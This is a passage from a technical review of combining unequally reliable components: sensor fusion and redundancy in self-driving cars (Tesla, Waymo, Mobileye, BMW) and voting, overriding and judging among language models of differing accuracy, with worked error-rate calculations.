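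MambaFusion learns a gate, based partly on the density of lidar points, the consistency of the camera views and the distance from the car. It also learns a variance for each sensor in each cell and combines the features by inverse-variance weighting. However, its training never compares the variances directly with measured errors, so the system could still understate a weak sensor's variance and give that sensor too much weight. Cao and colleagues' reliability map avoids this problem by setting weights from measured detection rates, but it covers only the conditions in which someone has measured those rates.

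### Choosing a sensor for each object

Cao and colleagues' measurements showed that the camera may be the better sensor for one object and lidar for another in the same scene. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) therefore chooses between the two sensors separately for each possible object.

Their detector has three branches: one uses camera features, one uses lidar features, and one uses both. A *router* takes the features around a possible object and a summary of conditions such as weather and time of day, and assigns each branch a probability. The branch with the highest probability then classifies and locates the object.

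Zhao and colleagues train the detector in stages. They first train each branch to detect objects separately, with its own loss, which reduces the competition between sensors. They then train the summary of conditions with written descriptions of the scenes. Finally, they train the router on scenes with simulated faults. The correct choice is the lidar branch if the camera is degraded, the camera branch if the lidar is degraded, and the fused branch if both work. Training in stages gave 71.1 mAP, compared with 65.7 for training everything at once.

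Routing did not reduce accuracy on clean data. A detector with only the fused branch scored 70.7, and the complete system scored 71.1. The router was essential, because the three branches without it scored only 52.4.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the detector in simulated weather that it had not been specifically trained for. It scored higher than BEVFusion in fog (69.2 against 54.1), rain (69.7 against 66.1), strong sunlight (68.3 against 64.4) and snow (64.8 against 62.8). Training the router on simulated faults had partly prepared it for degraded sensors, but the weather test is a better test of new conditions than removing the same sensor again.

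The comparison does not isolate the effect of routing, because Zhao and colleagues tested the version with only a fused branch on clean data but not in bad weather. It also omits RoboFusion, which scored 67.1 in snow according to Narayanan and colleagues, higher than either SARFusion or MambaFusion. Relative to clean conditions, SARFusion lost 1.9 points in fog and BEVFusion lost 14.4, but in snow SARFusion lost 6.3 and BEVFusion lost 5.7. Narayanan and colleagues attribute MambaFusion's weak snow result to damage to both sensors at once. Such damage is also a problem for a router, which may then have no good branch to choose.

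### Late fusion that depends on conditions

A builder can avoid the shared features by giving each sensor its own detector and combining the detectors' reports with Bayes' rule. As with the best vote weights, each report multiplies the odds by a factor, which here depends on the detector's measured rates of misses and false alarms. If the builder measures these rates separately for each context, such as dry days and wet nights, the system can use the factors that fit the current conditions.

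In the earlier example, a camera misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% on wet nights, and a radar misses 6% in both contexts. Suppose also that the camera gives false alarms in 1% of empty places and the radar in 5%, that one place in ten contains a pedestrian, and that the errors are independent within each context. If the radar reports a pedestrian and the camera does not, the radar's report multiplies the odds that a pedestrian is there by 0.94/0.05, or 18.8. The lack of a camera report multiplies them by 0.02/0.99 by day and by 0.20/0.99 on a wet night.

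| Miss rate assumed for the camera | Probability of a pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Day, 2% | 4% |
| Wet night, 20% | 30% |
| Average over all conditions, 3.8% | 7% |

A car that brakes when the probability reaches 20% would brake on the wet night if it used the right rates, but not if it used the average. Changing the rates requires no retraining, and an engineer can check every factor.

*Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2022) tested a Bayesian rule of this kind on detections from ordinary and thermal cameras. The rule achieved a relative improvement of more than 13% over earlier methods and still helped when the detectors' errors were not independent. This result supports late Bayesian fusion in general, but the rule did not use separate error rates for each context, so the benefit of adding them must be tested separately.

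On clean data, the method has the usual drawback of late fusion, which discards faint evidence before the merge. It also has no protection against a fault that nobody measured. If mud covers the camera on a dry day, the system still uses the dry-day error rates and treats the camera's lack of detections as strong evidence that the road is clear.

### Attacks on a single sensor

Several studies examine whether an attacker could defeat a fused detector through one sensor. In *Fusion is Not Enough* (2024), Cheng, Choi and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the detector's design and can place a printed pattern in the cameras' view, but does not interfere with the lidar. The attack worked against all seven detectors they tested, six camera-lidar and one camera-only. In one test it lowered mAP from 82.4 to 35.3.

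Correct lidar data were therefore not enough to protect these detectors, even though lidar usually contributes more to their accuracy than the camera does. Gates and routers trained on accidental faults may not help either, because a printed pattern can leave the image sharp and well lit, without the recognisable changes that fog and darkness cause.

In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (2021), Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network to compare its inputs, identify the one inconsistent with the others, and pass on only the rest. When one input was attacked, this improved object detection by 19.7% to 48.2% over earlier methods, with no loss on clean data. The approach suits systems with several overlapping sensors, because a disagreement between only two does not show which one is wrong.

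Tu, Li and colleagues tested a different defence in the same year, in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. Their attacker puts an object on the roof of a car to hide the car from a camera-lidar detector. The object affects both sensors, but the researchers traced the successful attacks mainly to the image features. Training on attacked scenes, combined with filtering noise from the features, made the detector much better at finding the hidden cars. This defence was less effective against false alarms, which the attack could cause far from the object.

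## Deciding which sensors to include and whether to process them separately

A builder can limit the harm a weak sensor does by leaving it out or processing its data separately, but both choices have drawbacks. In self-driving cars, Tesla uses only cameras, Waymo merges data from cameras, lidar and radar, and Mobileye, which supplies driving systems to carmakers, processes camera data separately from lidar and radar data. Each company is defending its own product, so its claims need checking.

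### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla's cars had a forward-facing radar until the company began removing it in 2021. Miller, in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, traces the reasoning to a company event in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, argued that people drive with their eyes and a brain, and that engineers designed signs, traffic lights and everything else on the road to be seen. He concluded that a self-driving car has to understand images, whatever other sensors it carries. He called lidar a crutch that gives a false sense of progress.

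Cost supports the same choice. According to Miller, a Waymo car in 2019 might have carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers, while Tesla's approach added perhaps $2,000 to a car. Because the hardware was cheap, Tesla could put cameras in every car it sold, and it had collected over a billion miles of driving data when Waymo had about 10 million. The price argument has weakened since then. Miller cites industry projections that by 2030 a full set of sensors, including several lidars, might add only $2,000 to $3,000.

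Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that extra sensors make a car less safe. In an August 2025 post reproduced in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla’s self-driving* (2025), he asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He wrote that this ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. In 2021, he told the article's author that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio.

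Removing the radar ends the disagreement but leaves the camera's errors in place. If the camera misses a stopped truck and the radar reports it, the disagreement is the only sign that something is wrong. Which sensor to trust depends on the conditions. In the earlier example of late fusion, a radar report that the camera did not confirm meant a 4% chance of a pedestrian by day and a 30% chance on a wet night. A system that uses the sensors' error rates for each condition can answer Musk's question case by case and give a useless sensor almost no weight.

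A system that misjudges how reliable its sensors are can't do this, and for such a system Musk is right. Park and colleagues showed the effect in bad-weather tests, where adding a camera to lidar and radar made the system perform worse. Musk's argument therefore applies to any sensor whose reliability the system misjudges, and it doesn't specifically favor keeping the cameras.

Musk's messages from 2021 narrow the claim further. He conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would beat vision alone, but said that no such radar existed. The author, who is strongly critical of Tesla, replied with examples and got no answer. Musk may still have been right about the coarse radar Tesla was using and the software that interpreted it. It is less clear whether Tesla later adopted high-resolution radar. Miller reports that it quietly added one to its newer hardware in late 2023, but this is hard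 to reconcile with Musk's post and with other accounts of the cars as camera-only.

The post also claims that sensor disagreement is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". That was false when he wrote it. According to Electrek, Waymo was already running driverless cars on freeways in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, although only employees could ride in them. Tesla's own robotaxis used freeways only with an employee supervising.

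The comparison with human drivers proves only that vision can be enough to drive as well as people do. Miller objects that cameras still can't match human eyes in low light, that drivers also use hearing and their sense of motion, and that people drive too badly to be a good standard. He also cites two fatal crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. Those crashes are weak evidence against relying on cameras alone, because Tesla was still fitting its cars with radar at the time.

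### Waymo's case for merging everything

Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argued the opposite in a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School. Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* quotes him as saying that the different sensors are "not backups to each other". Each has its own encoder, and the system fuses the results into a single view that he calls vastly superior to what any one sensor provides. In one of his examples, a dust storm in Phoenix, the camera image showed almost nothing, but lidar detected a pedestrian at the roadside.

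Dolgov accepts that cameras are a reasonable choice for driver assistance or for roughly matching human performance. But he says that for a car that has to be much safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces a safety curve that "flattens out way too early".

Invented numbers can illustrate how that could happen. Suppose that one hazard in 1,000 leaves no usable trace in the camera image, and that lidar reveals nine out of ten of these. Suppose also that the network misses some hazards that the sensors do capture, and that engineers cut these misses by 90% with each generation.

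| Misses by the network itself | All misses, cameras only | All misses, cameras and lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.11% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.02% |
| 0.001% | 0.101% | 0.011% |

In the first row, lidar makes little difference, so the two cars would look equally good in a demonstration at that stage. By the last row, the camera-only car misses nine times as many hazards, and the last tenfold improvement in its software has barely reduced its misses. Tesla's large collection of driving data can reduce the network's own misses but can't help it detect a pedestrian who never appeared in the image. The miss rate of the car with lidar also levels off, but at a lower value.

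The argument is valid, but its force depends on how many hazards the cameras can't capture. Dolgov's striking cases show that such hazards exist, but not how common they are. The number also depends on how the car drives. A camera-only car that slows down in glare and pulls over in a dust storm meets fewer hazards it can't see, but its service is slower and less frequent. Even a car with all three sensors sometimes has to do this. Miller describes a Waymo that drove through dense fog in San Francisco only until it reached a place to pull over, and then suspended the trip. The strategy requires the car to recognise that its cameras have become unreliable, an ability the US regulator is investigating in Tesla's software.

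Dolgov's remark about backups also needs some qualification. In another of his examples, a Waymo's wipers could not remove a branch stuck to the car, so it drove back to the depot using its other sensors as backups. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, called lidar and radar "an additional safety net" in an interview for *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025). Both descriptions can be true because lidar can replace a camera for locating a person but not for reading a traffic light.

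A fully fused network's main weakness is that it produces only one answer. If mud distorts the camera features, the system has no separate list of objects from the lidar to compare with the network's output. Weast (2020), writing for Intel, Mobileye's parent company, makes this objection in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, arguing that overlapping sensors in a single channel provide redundancy without independence because engineers designed the channel to rely on all of them at once. Miller says Waymo does keep its perception network separate from its planning network, so engineers can tell whether a mistake came from misreading the scene or from a bad decision. This separation still leaves the sensors merged.

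Engineers could restore the comparison by adding an output stage to each encoder, as Zhao and colleagues did with the separate camera and lidar branches of their detector. The extra outputs need computing power, and they are a useful check only if each is accurate enough to make a disagreement informative.

### Mobileye's case for separate channels

Mobileye divides perception into a camera-only subsystem and a lidar-radar subsystem. Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes them as two completely separate self-driving systems. The company tests each separately against a lower target than the whole car must meet, arguing that the chance of both missing an object is the product of their individual miss rates. This calculation assumes that the subsystems fail independently, but the camera and lidar detectors in the nuScenes test did not.

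In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, add an argument about training. They consider a yes-or-no question and three sources of evidence, each independently wrong with a small probability ε. Two sources, representing radar and lidar, give the answer directly. The third, representing the camera, spreads the answer over three numbers, each +1 or −1. Each number looks random on its own, and only the product of all three gives the answer.

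Training a separate model for each source and taking a majority vote reduces the error rate to the order of ε². A single network trained on all the inputs stays at an error rate of ε for about T/ε, where T is the time needed to learn the camera's part alone. If ε is one in 1,000, the network stays at that error rate for about 1,000 times T.

The example is artificial, but it isolates the competition that Huang and colleagues proved for a simplified network, in which the easy inputs leave the hard one undertrained. This is a reason not to train everything at once. Training each encoder separately and merging the features afterwards avoids much of the problem while keeping fusion.

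Separate channels need a rule for resolving disagreements. Braking whenever any of three sensors signals the need to brake would triple the unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. A two-out-of-three vote avoids this, but only for yes-or-no decisions. If three systems each place the lane slightly differently, no two agree exactly, so there is no majority to follow.

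Mobileye's solution gives the three systems different jobs. The *primary* produces an answer, such as the shape of the lane or a path for the car. The *guardian* only checks whether that answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it. Otherwise, it uses the answer already produced by the *fallback*, a second complete system.

For a braking decision, combining a primary, a guardian and a fallback sensor is the same as taking a majority vote. In Mobileye's example, the camera is the primary, the radar is the guardian and the lidar is the fallback. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them. If they disagree, the car follows the lidar, whose output must match one of the other two because there are only two options.

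The arrangement fails only when at least two of the three systems fail. The table assumes each system is wrong in 1% of cases, independently of the others.

| Primary | Guardian | How often | Car follows | Contribution to the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | 98.01% | Primary | None |
| Right | Wrongly rejects | 0.99% | Fallback | 0.0099% |
| Wrong | Rejects | 0.99% | Fallback | 0.0099% |
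| Wrong | Wrongly accepts | 0.01% | Primary | 0.01% |

The total is 0.03%, compared with 1% for the primary alone. If the three error rates are *p*, *g* and *f*, the general formula is

pg + pf + gf − 2pgf

A majority vote of three has the same error rate, so a weak guardian and a weak fallback can make the system less accurate than a strong primary alone.

The arrangement is also less reliable when the primary and the guardian fail on the same scenes. If all three systems are still wrong in 1% of cases, but the guardian accepts half of the primary's mistakes, the arrangement's error rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.5%. A guardian therefore has to use different data from the primary, and an assessor should measure the guardian's error rate on the cases that the primary gets wrong.

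### What separate channels give up

Each channel has to detect objects without the other's data. *Camera-Radar Perception for Autonomous Vehicles and ADAS* (2023) lists the loss of possibly important features among the drawbacks of late fusion, along with greater use of computing power and memory. The loss can be large. Liu and colleagues' detector scored half as high with cameras alone as with both sensors. A company that invests heavily in its camera channel will do better, but the channel still has to be good enough to drive without lidar, which is most of the problem Tesla is trying to solve.

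The car must also be able to act on the fallback's output wherever it drives. *The Safety Shell* (2023) points out that many fallbacks are simple, such as automatic emergency braking, and that stopping in the fast lane of a motorway is not safe. It adds that if a safety channel reports an object that does not exist, a harsh fallback makes the car less safe. Weast is less concerned about false alarms, saying that needless braking or swerving is uncomfortable but causes no crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. However, his own paper notes that people follow too closely.

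BMW sells a car that combines the two approaches. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind the company's Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour and lets the driver look away from the road. A *comfort channel* fuses data from all the sensors and does the ordinary driving. Camera, radar and lidar also each have a separate channel that calculates its own safety limits. If the car violates the limits of at least two channels, it switches to a safe fallback path.

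In Werling and colleagues' simplified example, each channel tracks the objects ahead and checks the distance to them. If an object in the car's lane is too close, the channel requests emergency braking, and the car brakes if two of the three channels request it. The channels learn from separately collected data, to make simultaneous failures less likely. The vote also guards against braking for an object that isn't there, which Werling and colleagues treat as a separate hazard.

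This design keeps the faint evidence that only a fused network can use, while still providing separate outputs to check the result against. The separate channels also have a much simpler task, since they only have to detect danger. But they are not fully separate. All three use an estimate of the lane's position, which in the simplified example comes from a camera and map data, so an error in it could also cause errors in the radar and lidar channels. Werling and colleagues call the channels "mostly" independent and leave errors in the lane estimate out of the example.

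The two-out-of-three rule also misses many more obstacles when one channel fails undetected. If each channel independently misses 1% of obstacles, the vote misses 0.03%. If one channel then goes blind undetected, the other two must both detect the obstacle, and the miss rate rises to 2%, twice that of a single working channel.

BMW's task is easier than a robotaxi's because stopping in the lane is an acceptable fallback in crawling traffic, and a driver is there to take over afterwards. On an open motorway, the same architecture would need a fallback that can keep driving.

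### Why crash records don't settle the dispute

Electrek reports that Waymo has had 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have over 220 million miles, and that Tesla's robotaxis crash about three times as often as human drivers even with a safety monitor on board. Electrek says these results fit the ceiling Dolgov described.

These records come from companies that differ in far more than their sensors. Waymo uses detailed maps, which Musk rejects, and the two fleets have different software, routes and operating rules. One figure also counts serious injuries, while the other counts crashes. Miller calculates that Tesla had one crash every 2,300 miles in the first month of its Austin service, but that figure is based on only three crashes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one every 800 miles to one every 11,000.

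General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, also used lidar and radar, and it never recovered from a serious accident in San Francisco. Its failure is no better as evidence about lidar than Tesla's crashes are as evidence about cameras. Thirumalai told Mathews that Waymo's system can't be compared statistically with others because companies lack comparable safety measures. Waymo's record is good evidence that a car with fused sensors can be very safe, but it can't show how safe the car would be without lidar.

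A controlled comparison would remove a sensor from a driving system, retrain the system without it, and run both versions on the same roads. Neither Musk, in his posts, nor Dolgov, in his talk, cites such a test in the remarks Electrek reports. The closest evidence comes from studies of fusion networks, several of which compare a detector with and without a sensor on the same recorded scenes. They found that an extra sensor usually improves detection when it works well but can worsen it when it doesn't. However, these studies scored lists of detected objects, and missing a cone far from the car's path lowers such a score without endangering anyone.

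A company with a full set of sensors could get closer to an answer by running a retrained camera-only version of its system on recordings of its past drives and counting how often that version would have braked too late. This would not account for how a camera-only car might drive differently, for example by slowing down earlier in fog.

### Questions to answer before adding or removing a component

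1. What does this component detect that the others miss, and in which conditions? The joint error table answers this, provided that the test set includes the nights, weather and small objects for which the builder wants the component.
2. Does any task depend on this component alone? Removing it then means giving up the task or restricting where and when the system operates.
3. How will the system know when the component is weak? The builder should test the combination with the component degraded as well as absent, and compare it with a version trained without the component. If the combination loses, the builder has to fix the weighting or leave the component out.
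4. Does the safety argument count the component as a backup? If so, it needs a channel with its own answer, and someone has to trace what that channel shares with the others, including maps, lane estimates, clocks, power and training data.
5. If this component is the only one left, what can the system still do safely? A channel that can bring a car to a halt in a traffic jam may be no use at 120 kilometres per hour.
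6. How many false alarms will it add, and what will each one cost?
7. Would the same money reduce more errors elsewhere? A lens cleaner or a second camera at a different angle may prevent more misses than a new kind of sensor, especially if the system can't yet tell when to trust the new sensor.

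## Combining language models of unequal accuracy

A builder who can make fifteen language model calls per question can ask fifteen models once each or ask the best model fifteen times. Repeated calls can help because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary, and a vote over several answers is usually more accurate than a single answer. A pool of different models is therefore worth building only if it beats the best model used alone with the same computing budget. Most published experiments compare the pool with a weaker baseline, such as the pool's average member.

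Besides taking equal or weighted votes, builders can keep one model's answer unless another model overrides it, or select a few models from a larger set before combining their answers.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Accuracy ranged from 57.7% for Command R to 90.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an average of about 75%. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, well above the average but below each of the four most accurate models. The vote also needed 15 times as many calls as Gemini alone.

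Shared errors explain much of this result. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. An attractive wrong option can therefore win the vote.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively know the answers, but that no rule can recover them without supervision. The 98.4% is weak evidence of collective knowledge, because 15 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 98.7% of the time. The experiment also tested only an equal vote of all 15 models, so a vote among the four that scored above 85% might do better.

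### When a second model helps

In *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, Ali (2026) derives a rule for pairs of models. The more accurate model is the primary and the other is the secondary. Each model answers every question 24 times. For each answer, the system takes the share of each model's votes that the answer received, multiplies the secondary's share by a weight, and adds the two together.

Compared with the primary alone, pooling can gain on *rescue* questions, where only the secondary is right, and lose on *damage* questions, where only the primary is right. The gain in accuracy is approximately

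αr − γd

where r and d are the shares of rescue and damage questions, α is the fraction of rescue questions that the pooled vote gets right, and γ is the fraction of damage questions that it gets wrong. The exact law adds two terms, because pooling can occasionally correct an answer that both models got wrong or spoil one that both got right. Each of these terms averaged less than 0.12 percentage points in all three of Ali's datasets.

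The primary's lead in accuracy, Δ, equals d − r. A less accurate secondary therefore always brings more questions to damage than to rescue, and pooling helps only if

α/γ > 1 + Δ/r

Ali measured α and γ on 3,000 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test, using all 45 pairs of ten open models. When the secondary had 40% of the vote, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. Rescues probably succeed more often because the primary's 24 answers are more scattered when it is wrong, so it is easier to outvote. The table applies these averages to invented pairs in which 8% of questions are rescue questions.

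| Primary's lead (points) | Damage questions | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.70 | 1.65 | +1.05 |
| 8 | 16% | 2.70 | 2.64 | +0.06 |
| 14 | 22% | 2.70 | 3.63 | −0.93 |

The share of rescue questions depends on how far the models' errors overlap. If the primary has accuracy p and the secondary has accuracy q, then

r = q(1 − p)(1 − h)

where h is 0 if the models fail independently and 1 if the secondary is never right when the primary is wrong. With accuracies of 70% and 60%, r is 18% under independence but only 8.1% if h is 0.55. The measured values of h on SuperGPQA ran from 0.48 to 0.78. The ordinary correlation between two models' results was almost useless for predicting which pairs would gain, because it also depends on the difference in their accuracy.

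When the secondary model had 40% of the vote, 20 of the 45 pairs gained on SuperGPQA. Only 11 gained on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, and only 7 on a set of 98 digital-forensics questions that the models investigated with software tools.

The effect of combining two models depends on the gap in their accuracy. On SuperGPQA, Gemma-4-31B scored 69.0% and Qwen3.6-27B scored 67.9%, and an equal vote of the two scored 70.8%. In forensics, Qwen scored 31.1% and Gemma 22.4%, and giving Gemma 40% of the vote lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. When Gemma's weight was between a twelfth and a sixth of Qwen's, Gemma could break ties among Qwen's answers but could not outvote them when they all agreed, and accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points. That gain came from two questions, so it may be due to chance.

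A pair of models can improve greatly on its primary model and still be less accurate than a stronger model alone. The pair that gained most on SuperGPQA, Magistral-Small and MedGemma-27B, rose by 2.7 points to about 50%. Gemma-4-31B alone scored 19 points higher than that pair with half as many answers. Even the successful Gemma–Qwen pair used 48 answers per question against 24 for Gemma alone, so the comparison does not show how accurate Gemma would have been with 48.

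### Questions that neither model knows

Ali simulated *contested questions*, whose answers neither model knows. On these questions, each model gives the right answer only at its average rate and spreads its other votes among the wrong options. The leading answer is only narrowly ahead, so scattered votes from a weaker model can change which answer wins.

In the simulation, 45% of the questions were contested, each question had four options, and the primary led by 10 points. An equal vote gained about 8 points when the models' mean accuracy was near 45%. When mean accuracy was below about 30%, pooling did harm at every weight tested, because it could correct few answers and overturn many narrow leads. Ali places the forensic questions in this low-accuracy range. The 45% share of contested questions is an assumption, so the simulation explains how pooling can do harm but gives no threshold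 that a builder can rely on.

A builder with labelled questions can often skip the formula and test the vote directly. With only two answers per question from each model, a direct test ranked the pairs more accurately than the formula. The formula is more useful when a builder has only one answer per question. The weights also matter. On held-out SuperGPQA questions, an equal vote lost 0.77 points for the average pair, while weights chosen on the other questions gained 0.51.

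### Letting one model override another

*When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that starts from a majority vote over 16 responses by a base model. A helper model then gives eight responses, and the system changes its answer only if enough of them agree on a different answer. The test used 150 competition-mathematics questions and three open models. The weakest, R1-8B, scored 69.6% with 16 responses, and the strongest, Qwen3-30B, scored 84.0% with eight.

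The table shows what happened when Qwen3-30B acted as the helper for R1-8B.

| Helper responses that must agree | Change from R1-8B alone (points) | Difference from Qwen3-30B's eight responses alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | +14.0 | −0.4 |
| 6 of 8 | +8.4 | −6.0 |
| 7 of 8 | +5.6 | −8.9 |
| 8 of 8 | +0.9 | −13.6 |

Adding the helper raised the weaker model's score by up to 14 points, but the combination never scored higher than the helper's eight responses alone, even though it used 24 responses. The smallest difference, 0.4 points, could be due to chance, but the others are clear losses. When the helper's responses are too divided to override the vote, the system falls back on the weaker model, and a stricter override rule makes this happen more often.

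The result was less certain for models of similar accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b as the base (81.3%) and Qwen3-30B as the helper, the combination scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B's 16-response vote when five responses had to agree. The 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

Running code corrected errors more dependably. Ma and Zhang had each model write eight programs to calculate the answer and ran them. When at least six programs had to agree, the programs corrected 2.6 wrong votes per 100 questions and overturned no correct ones. Eight more ordinary responses from the same model, under the same rule, raised accuracy by only 0.15 points. In a smaller test, gpt-oss-20b predicted what its programs would output instead of running them, and the predictions changed no answers. Running the same programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, but changed the answers to only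 five questions.

These programs can produce answers that were not among the original responses. When the majority vote was wrong, the 16 responses included the right answer in only 43% of cases, so a method that picks one of them could not correct most of the errors.

### Choosing models for what they add

Because language models do not fail independently, the five most accurate models are not always the best set of five. In *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) build the set one model at a time. At each step they add the model whose answers give the most information about the truth, given the answers of the models already in the set.

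One experiment compared selecting models by accuracy with selecting them by information, using 12 models and 8,366 true-or-false statements made from medical exam questions. It used 80% of the statements to measure how the models err together and the rest for testing. In one run, both methods began with GPT-5-chat (83.1% accurate) and GPT-4.1 (82.2%). Selection by accuracy then added GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini, which are also OpenAI models. Selection by information added Qwen3-235b, which was less accurate at 77.4% but came from a different family, and then Kimi K2 (76.3%) and Gemini-2.5-flash (72.9%).

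Across all runs, five models selected by information were wrong on 16.3% of statements on average, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. Penalising all similarity between models' answers did not work. That method chose LLaMA-3.1-8b (66.0% accuracy) as its second model, and its error rate levelled off at about 17.3%.

Combining models also gave little benefit over using a single model. GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of statements in the run described above, so the five most accurate models together did no better than it did alone. Selecting models by information lowered the error rate by roughly 0.6 percentage points but required five times as many calls.

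Turkmen and colleagues combined the models' answers by looking up how often a statement was true when the models gave that pattern of answers, rather than by taking a majority vote. Five models can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096, many of which rarely occur in the data. This is one reason their error rate rose again when they added more models.

Shared difficulty also sets a limit. If every model has error rate e and every pair is equally correlated, the error rate of an ever-larger pool approaches

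Φ(Φ⁻¹(e)/√ρ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. The correlation ρ applies to hidden scores that determine whether each model errs, so it is not the same number as the correlation between the errors themselves. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 12.8% if ρ is 0.55, the average that Turkmen and colleagues measured on the medical statements. If ρ is 0.8, the upper end of the range within a model family, the limit is 17.3%. On film reviews, where ρ averaged 0.90, the choice of models made little difference.

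### Judges in place of votes

A builder can also have a model judge the competing answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with majority votes in four systems in which several model-based agents work on the same problem. An ordinary judge did about as well as a vote. In a system where the agents debate, for example, the judge averaged 55.9% over four benchmarks and the vote averaged 56.3%.

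Yang and colleagues' own method finds the steps where the agents' reasoning diverges and has the judge compare only the evidence at those points. It averaged 59.9% in the debating system, and across all four systems it averaged about 3.2 points more than voting. They also trained the judge on labelled examples so that it would not simply favour the more popular answer, an advantage the vote did not have. All their models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain may not carry over to stronger models.

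A stronger judge does not always improve accuracy. When Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-120b choose among R1-8B's five most frequent answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test questions but fell by 1.1 points on the development questions. A builder who can afford the larger model should also test how well that model answers the questions on its own.

Panels of language models can grade answers as well as choose between them. Manrique and colleagues had GLM 5.2 and GPT-4.1 grade 11,055 written legal answers and averaged their scores. Averaging reduces the errors that only one judge makes, but not the errors that both share. GLM 5.2 was also one of the 15 models under test, and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-5.4, which ranked first with 0.451 against 0.447 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A separate judge and legal experts who did not know which model had written each answer produced similar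 rankings. A large bias toward either model is therefore unlikely, but a small one could still account for GPT-5.4's lead of 0.004.

### Programs written by agents

Voting looks more successful when models write code. In the million-input test by Ron and colleagues, a majority vote of three programs cut average failures from 387.44 to 130.99. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so no vote could improve on the best of them.

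Most of the fall in failures came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, and these account for 218 of the 387 failures in the single-program average. Voting was much less effective against a mistake that many programs shared. For example, the task included checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

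The published counts closely match what would result if 18 of the 48 programs, or 37.5%, all failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote of three programs would fail on those inputs if at least two came from this group, which is true of 31% of possible trios. Voting therefore protected against an unusually bad program but did little about the common mistake. That protection is still useful because all 48 programs had passed the same 200 acceptance tests, so the tests could not identify the bad one.

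Nogueira and colleagues propose *redundancy effectiveness* as a measure of how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting. It is the improvement of a vote over its average member, divided by the improvement expected if the members failed independently. It is 1 if the vote achieves all of the expected improvement, and 0 if the vote is no better than its average member.

One study gave twelve models 224 programming problems in five languages and kept the programs that passed three basic tests. It then simulated votes among these programs, counting a vote as reliable only if it passed every remaining test for a problem. Reliability averaged 0.88 for single programs and 0.91 for votes of five. The effectiveness of those votes was 0.44, which implies that independent failures would have given a reliability of about 0.95.

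| Programs in the vote | All combinations | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Using different programming languages helped less, raising effectiveness from 0.37 to 0.44, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

Because effectiveness uses the average member as its baseline, a high value does not show that the vote beats the best member. The earlier vote of three independent components with error rates of 5%, 20% and 20% has an effectiveness of 1, although it does worse than its best member. Conversely, votes of five programs from one model had an effectiveness of only 0.24 but a reliability of 0.94, higher than the 0.91 for mixed votes. The strongest models probably supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests, and therefore more of the single-model groups. A builder can use effectiveness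 to see how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting, but to choose a system, the builder needs to compare its reliability with that of the best model.

### Whether better models make more similar mistakes

Ali's SuperGPQA data suggest that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, which would reduce how much pools of strong models gain from voting. For pairs from different families, the overlap measure h averages 0.66 among the four most accurate models and 0.54 among the four least accurate. When Ali added a third model to pairs of leading models, it contributed almost nothing, because its correct votes mostly duplicated the second model's.

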